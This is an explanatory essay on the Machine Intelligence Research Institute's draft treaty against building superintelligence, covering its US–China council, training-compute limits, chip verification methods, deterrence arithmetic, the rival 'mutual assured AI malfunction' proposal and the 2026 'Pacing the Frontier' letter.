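No government is known to have proposed a treaty against building superintelligence as researchers define it. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about such systems for about two decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains 15 articles of treaty text and a commentary. They fear that a superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, because nobody can reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government wants such a treaty yet, but they want a draft ready in case leaders change their minds.

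### A treaty run by two governments

The agreement's executive council would have two members, the United States and China. Both would have to consent to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. They could admit other countries to the council. They could also amend the treaty for every member without the others ratifying the change.

The United States and China get this power because they are closest to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, the next country might need a couple of years.

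A council of two could decide quickly, but other governments would resent it. India never accepted the privileges that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five states, and this draft would give two states even more power. The main incentive to join is access to hardware, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the agreement.

Taiwan is a special problem because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and China does not accept Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

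### Limits on computing power

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability or reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which inspectors can count.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
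|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer submits its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban |
| More than 10²³, when retraining an existing model | Ban |

The upper limit is low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but companies could not build better ones of the same general kind. The technical body could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

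A developer who exceeded a limit without permission would be in breach whatever the purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions. The same would have been true of national uranium mines under the American plan of 1946.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be kept in a declared and monitored building. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

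The number 16 comes from a calculation that a group of these chips small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to be of much use. At a realistic speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 10,000 of the chips would reach 10²⁴ in little more than a day.

The draft also restricts research, because a better training method can achieve the same result with fewer operations. Each government would have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

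### What happens after a violation

A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, avoid civilian harm where it could and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large groups of chips first and could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

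Challenge inspections need the consent of the whole council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Findings of a violation seem to need the same consent. The draft drops Baruch's 1946 demand that no country be able to veto its own punishment, in order to keep both powers in the treaty. To compensate, it places inspectors permanently at declared sites and lets both countries gather their own intelligence. But if American spies found a secret data centre in China and China refused an inspection, the United States would have to accept the refusal or act alone.

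### What the draft borrows

Most of these provisions have precedents, which Scher and colleagues list article by article. They say the precedents show that governments can agree to such measures but don't show that the measures would work for AI. The older treaties had mixed results.

| Provision in the draft | Precedent | How the precedent fared |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling below what states already have | Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The navies scrapped dozens of ships; Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave |
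| A register of sites, with inspections | START I, 1991, on long-range nuclear weapons | Both sides cut their forces; it expired in 2009 |
| Monitors at factories | INF Treaty, 1987 | Monitors watched missile plants until 2001 |
| Inspection of civilian industry | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The IAEA monitors over 700 facilities; North Korea left |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No member asked for one in its first 25 years in force |

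### How inspectors could tell what chips are doing

To verify AI development, inspectors must confirm both that a country's declared data centres are being used as the country says and that it has no undeclared ones (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

Some compliance checks need no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say governments could start immediately. But a camera cannot show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

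One way to check compliance resembles an audit. The data centre's operator keeps a register of every job its chips perform. Inspectors choose some of the jobs, rerun parts of them on computers that both countries trust, and check whether the results match. They then add up the chip-hours and check whether those left unexplained would be enough for a banned training run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 3.9% of the total. If inspectors can account for 97% of the hours, the remainder is too small for a banned run that month. Larger data centres are easier to find, but inspectors must account for a greater share of their hours. With 100,000 chips, a banned run would take only 0.39% of the hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6%.

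Another method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished one. If inspectors ensured that each small group of chips had only slow connections to the others, a company could still serve its customers but could not use the whole data centre to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access for inspectors, who would not have to read any code.

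### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the possible methods into six "layers". Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, and together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

| Layer | What it could detect | How ready it is | Secrets it might expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has run | Simple versions are common; secure ones need more research and perhaps new chips | Models, code and data |
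| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Needs design and testing; some versions could fit existing chips | The data that the chips exchange |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated jobs | More computing than declared, or false descriptions of it | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers both sides trust | Little from the meters; code and data from the repeated jobs |
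| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start now; effectiveness unclear | Whatever an employee knows |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear | Research plans and private matters |
| National intelligence | Any of the above | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the evidence | Whatever spies find, and their methods if they reveal it |

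The first three layers could in theory protect secrets better than a human inspector does. A sealed device that both countries had examined could compare a chip's activity with the declared job and report only whether they matched. An American company could prove that it had stayed within a limit without showing its model to China. But each country would need to be sure the other had not tampered with the device, and nobody has yet built and thoroughly tested one that could withstand a determined state.

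The other three layers rely on people and are much closer to ready. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large project is hard to keep secret, but an employee in a closed state risks far more by talking than one in an open state. The treaty draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, though they would have to leave the country first, as the defectors who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

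Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. Governments in a hurry could therefore send more inspectors while engineers develop better devices. But inspectors with wide access would also see more of what a rival wants to hide, the same difficulty Zaidi and Dafoe found in the 1946 atomic talks.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but their evidence was existing research and 18 expert interviews, not trials against a real opponent. They also studied cases where thousands of chips are used for several months, whereas the draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such a low limit would be hard to enforce, because smaller groups of chips are harder to find.

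### What changed in 2026

Late in 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most verification methods would take years to develop, but that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI. Some of them are well placed to know what the hardware can do, so the proposals had probably not yet become working systems.

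Progress in AI has made inspection harder. Checking that nobody is training a new model is easier than checking what existing models are used for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought checks on use could wait, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. According to the July 2026 letter quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’ before Altman’s White House*, leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a data centre that only runs finished models could produce the research that the draft prohibits. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the models are working on as well as how many operations a training run uses.

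### How likely must detection be?

The prisoner's dilemma used earlier gives a rough estimate of how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Each side gets 3 if both comply, while a side that cheats gets 1 if its rival detects it and *W* if not. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating yields *W*(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, so complying is better when *d* is greater than (*W* − 3) ÷ (*W* − 1).

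| Payoff from undetected cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 75% |
| 21 | 90% |

The more a state expects to gain from winning the race, the better inspectors must be at catching cheating. Heavier penalties can partly make up for weaker inspections. If undetected cheating earns 9 points and getting caught leaves the cheat with −3 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 75% back to 50%.

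Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. Suppose each of the three layers that depend on people independently has a 25% chance of exposing a violation. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. That would be enough if undetected cheating were worth 5, but not if it were worth 9. Adding three equally good technical layers would raise the chance to 82%. In practice the layers are not fully independent, since a workforce too loyal to produce a whistleblower will also be discreet in interviews. Detection must also come before the violator has finished, which might leave only weeks.

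Much of the dispute over such a treaty is about the value of *W*. Scher and colleagues think that if any state built superintelligence soon, it would lose control of it and everyone would die. On that view *W* is below 3, and a government that understood the danger would comply even without inspections. Inspectors would be needed mainly because each government doubts that its rival understands the danger. A government that expects to control superintelligence and dominate the world with it might put *W* far above 21, and then no realistic inspection system would deter it. Experts who convinced both governments that control is unlikely could therefore do more for the treaty than better sensors would.

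### Objections to a halt

Better algorithms could make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. They reply that the technical body could lower the limits and that the ban on research would slow the improvements. But lower limits would eventually bring ordinary computers under monitoring, which they consider wrong and perhaps impossible. The plan therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify because a few people can work on a new idea without a data centre.

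Others doubt that anyone could enforce a treaty against a major power. The draft's precedents for Protective Actions are the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the sabotage and later bombing of Iran's nuclear plants. Neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea built them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who believed their countries faced extinction would take risks they refuse today. They also mention that the United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's chips, though the draft does not require this. Without a similar mechanism, the treaty would hold between the two council members only while both preferred it to a race.

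Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would also deprive people of useful technology, and they think it might have to last for decades. Their draft would allow existing models and many specialised systems to continue, and they think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the loss. AI researchers disagree about whether the chance is that high. In a 2023 survey the draft's proponents cite, 38% of the researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

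Monitoring would also concentrate power, because governments would register computers, read companies' code and keep track of where researchers work. Scher and colleagues answer that a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave the world's most powerful technology in the hands of between one and ten people, and that a treaty could limit what inspectors may do. Baker and colleagues, who share the concern, would confine monitoring to very large computing projects and require several countries to approve any use of the equipment to shut chips down. These safeguards would protect governments from one another more than they would protect a researcher whose own government used the treaty as a reason to watch him.

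### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to lead Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any great power would spy on and sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it, first with hackers and if necessary with missiles. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If governments expect such sabotage, they gain little by racing ahead.

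Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a plan that directly reduces what governments gain from racing and doesn't require them to sign or ratify a treaty or trust each other. They want governments to make their threats clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Critics think the nuclear comparison is weak. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough or stop it reliably. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody outside the project may know how close it is. Destroying a data centre might delay the project by only months. Governments that feared attack would also be more likely to hide and protect their projects, and a strike on American or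 Chinese soil could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent. Supporters can reply that great powers would consider sabotage anyway, so discussing the threats openly is safer.

Both plans depend on the threat of sabotage, and Scher and colleagues describe deterrence as central to the treaty draft. The treaty adds a limit that both sides know in advance. A government that finds an unapproved training run of 10²⁵ operations knows that its rival has broken the rules. Under deterrence alone, it would have to guess which project is dangerous enough to attack.

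### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

According to Financial Express, the letter asks the American government to support international work on controlling the speed of automated AI development through technology and rules. It does not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories want to be able to slow development if they need to. They argue that no company or country will slow down alone because of competition, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Ilya Sutskever,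 who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

This is a much smaller request than the draft treaty. A government could fund research on verification without limiting any company, and could still refuse a treaty later. OpenAI as a company backed the aim and offered to contribute to work led by the American government, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said society might need time to adapt to new abilities.

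The signatories know the technology better than almost anyone, but those named in press accounts are all from companies outside China, so the letter is weak evidence that the rival sides agree. Some governments may also suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their lead.

The White House is not known to have answered the letter directly, but its view became clear in September. Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down and the government to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate, and President Trump rejected the idea within two days, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. He wrote that the government already had great power over the companies, that the campaign against AI pleased only China, and that whoever wins in AI wins overall, so in the terms of the game he put a high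 value on *W*.

Other American politicians were divided. Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, relaying the Associated Press, reports that Vice President Vance was cautious and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House, while Democrats pressed for action. The legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws had already urged companies to slow down together, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that said such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

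In a smaller step, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but it had not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Foreign governments therefore could not see what American companies had agreed to test, or propose the same tests to their own companies.
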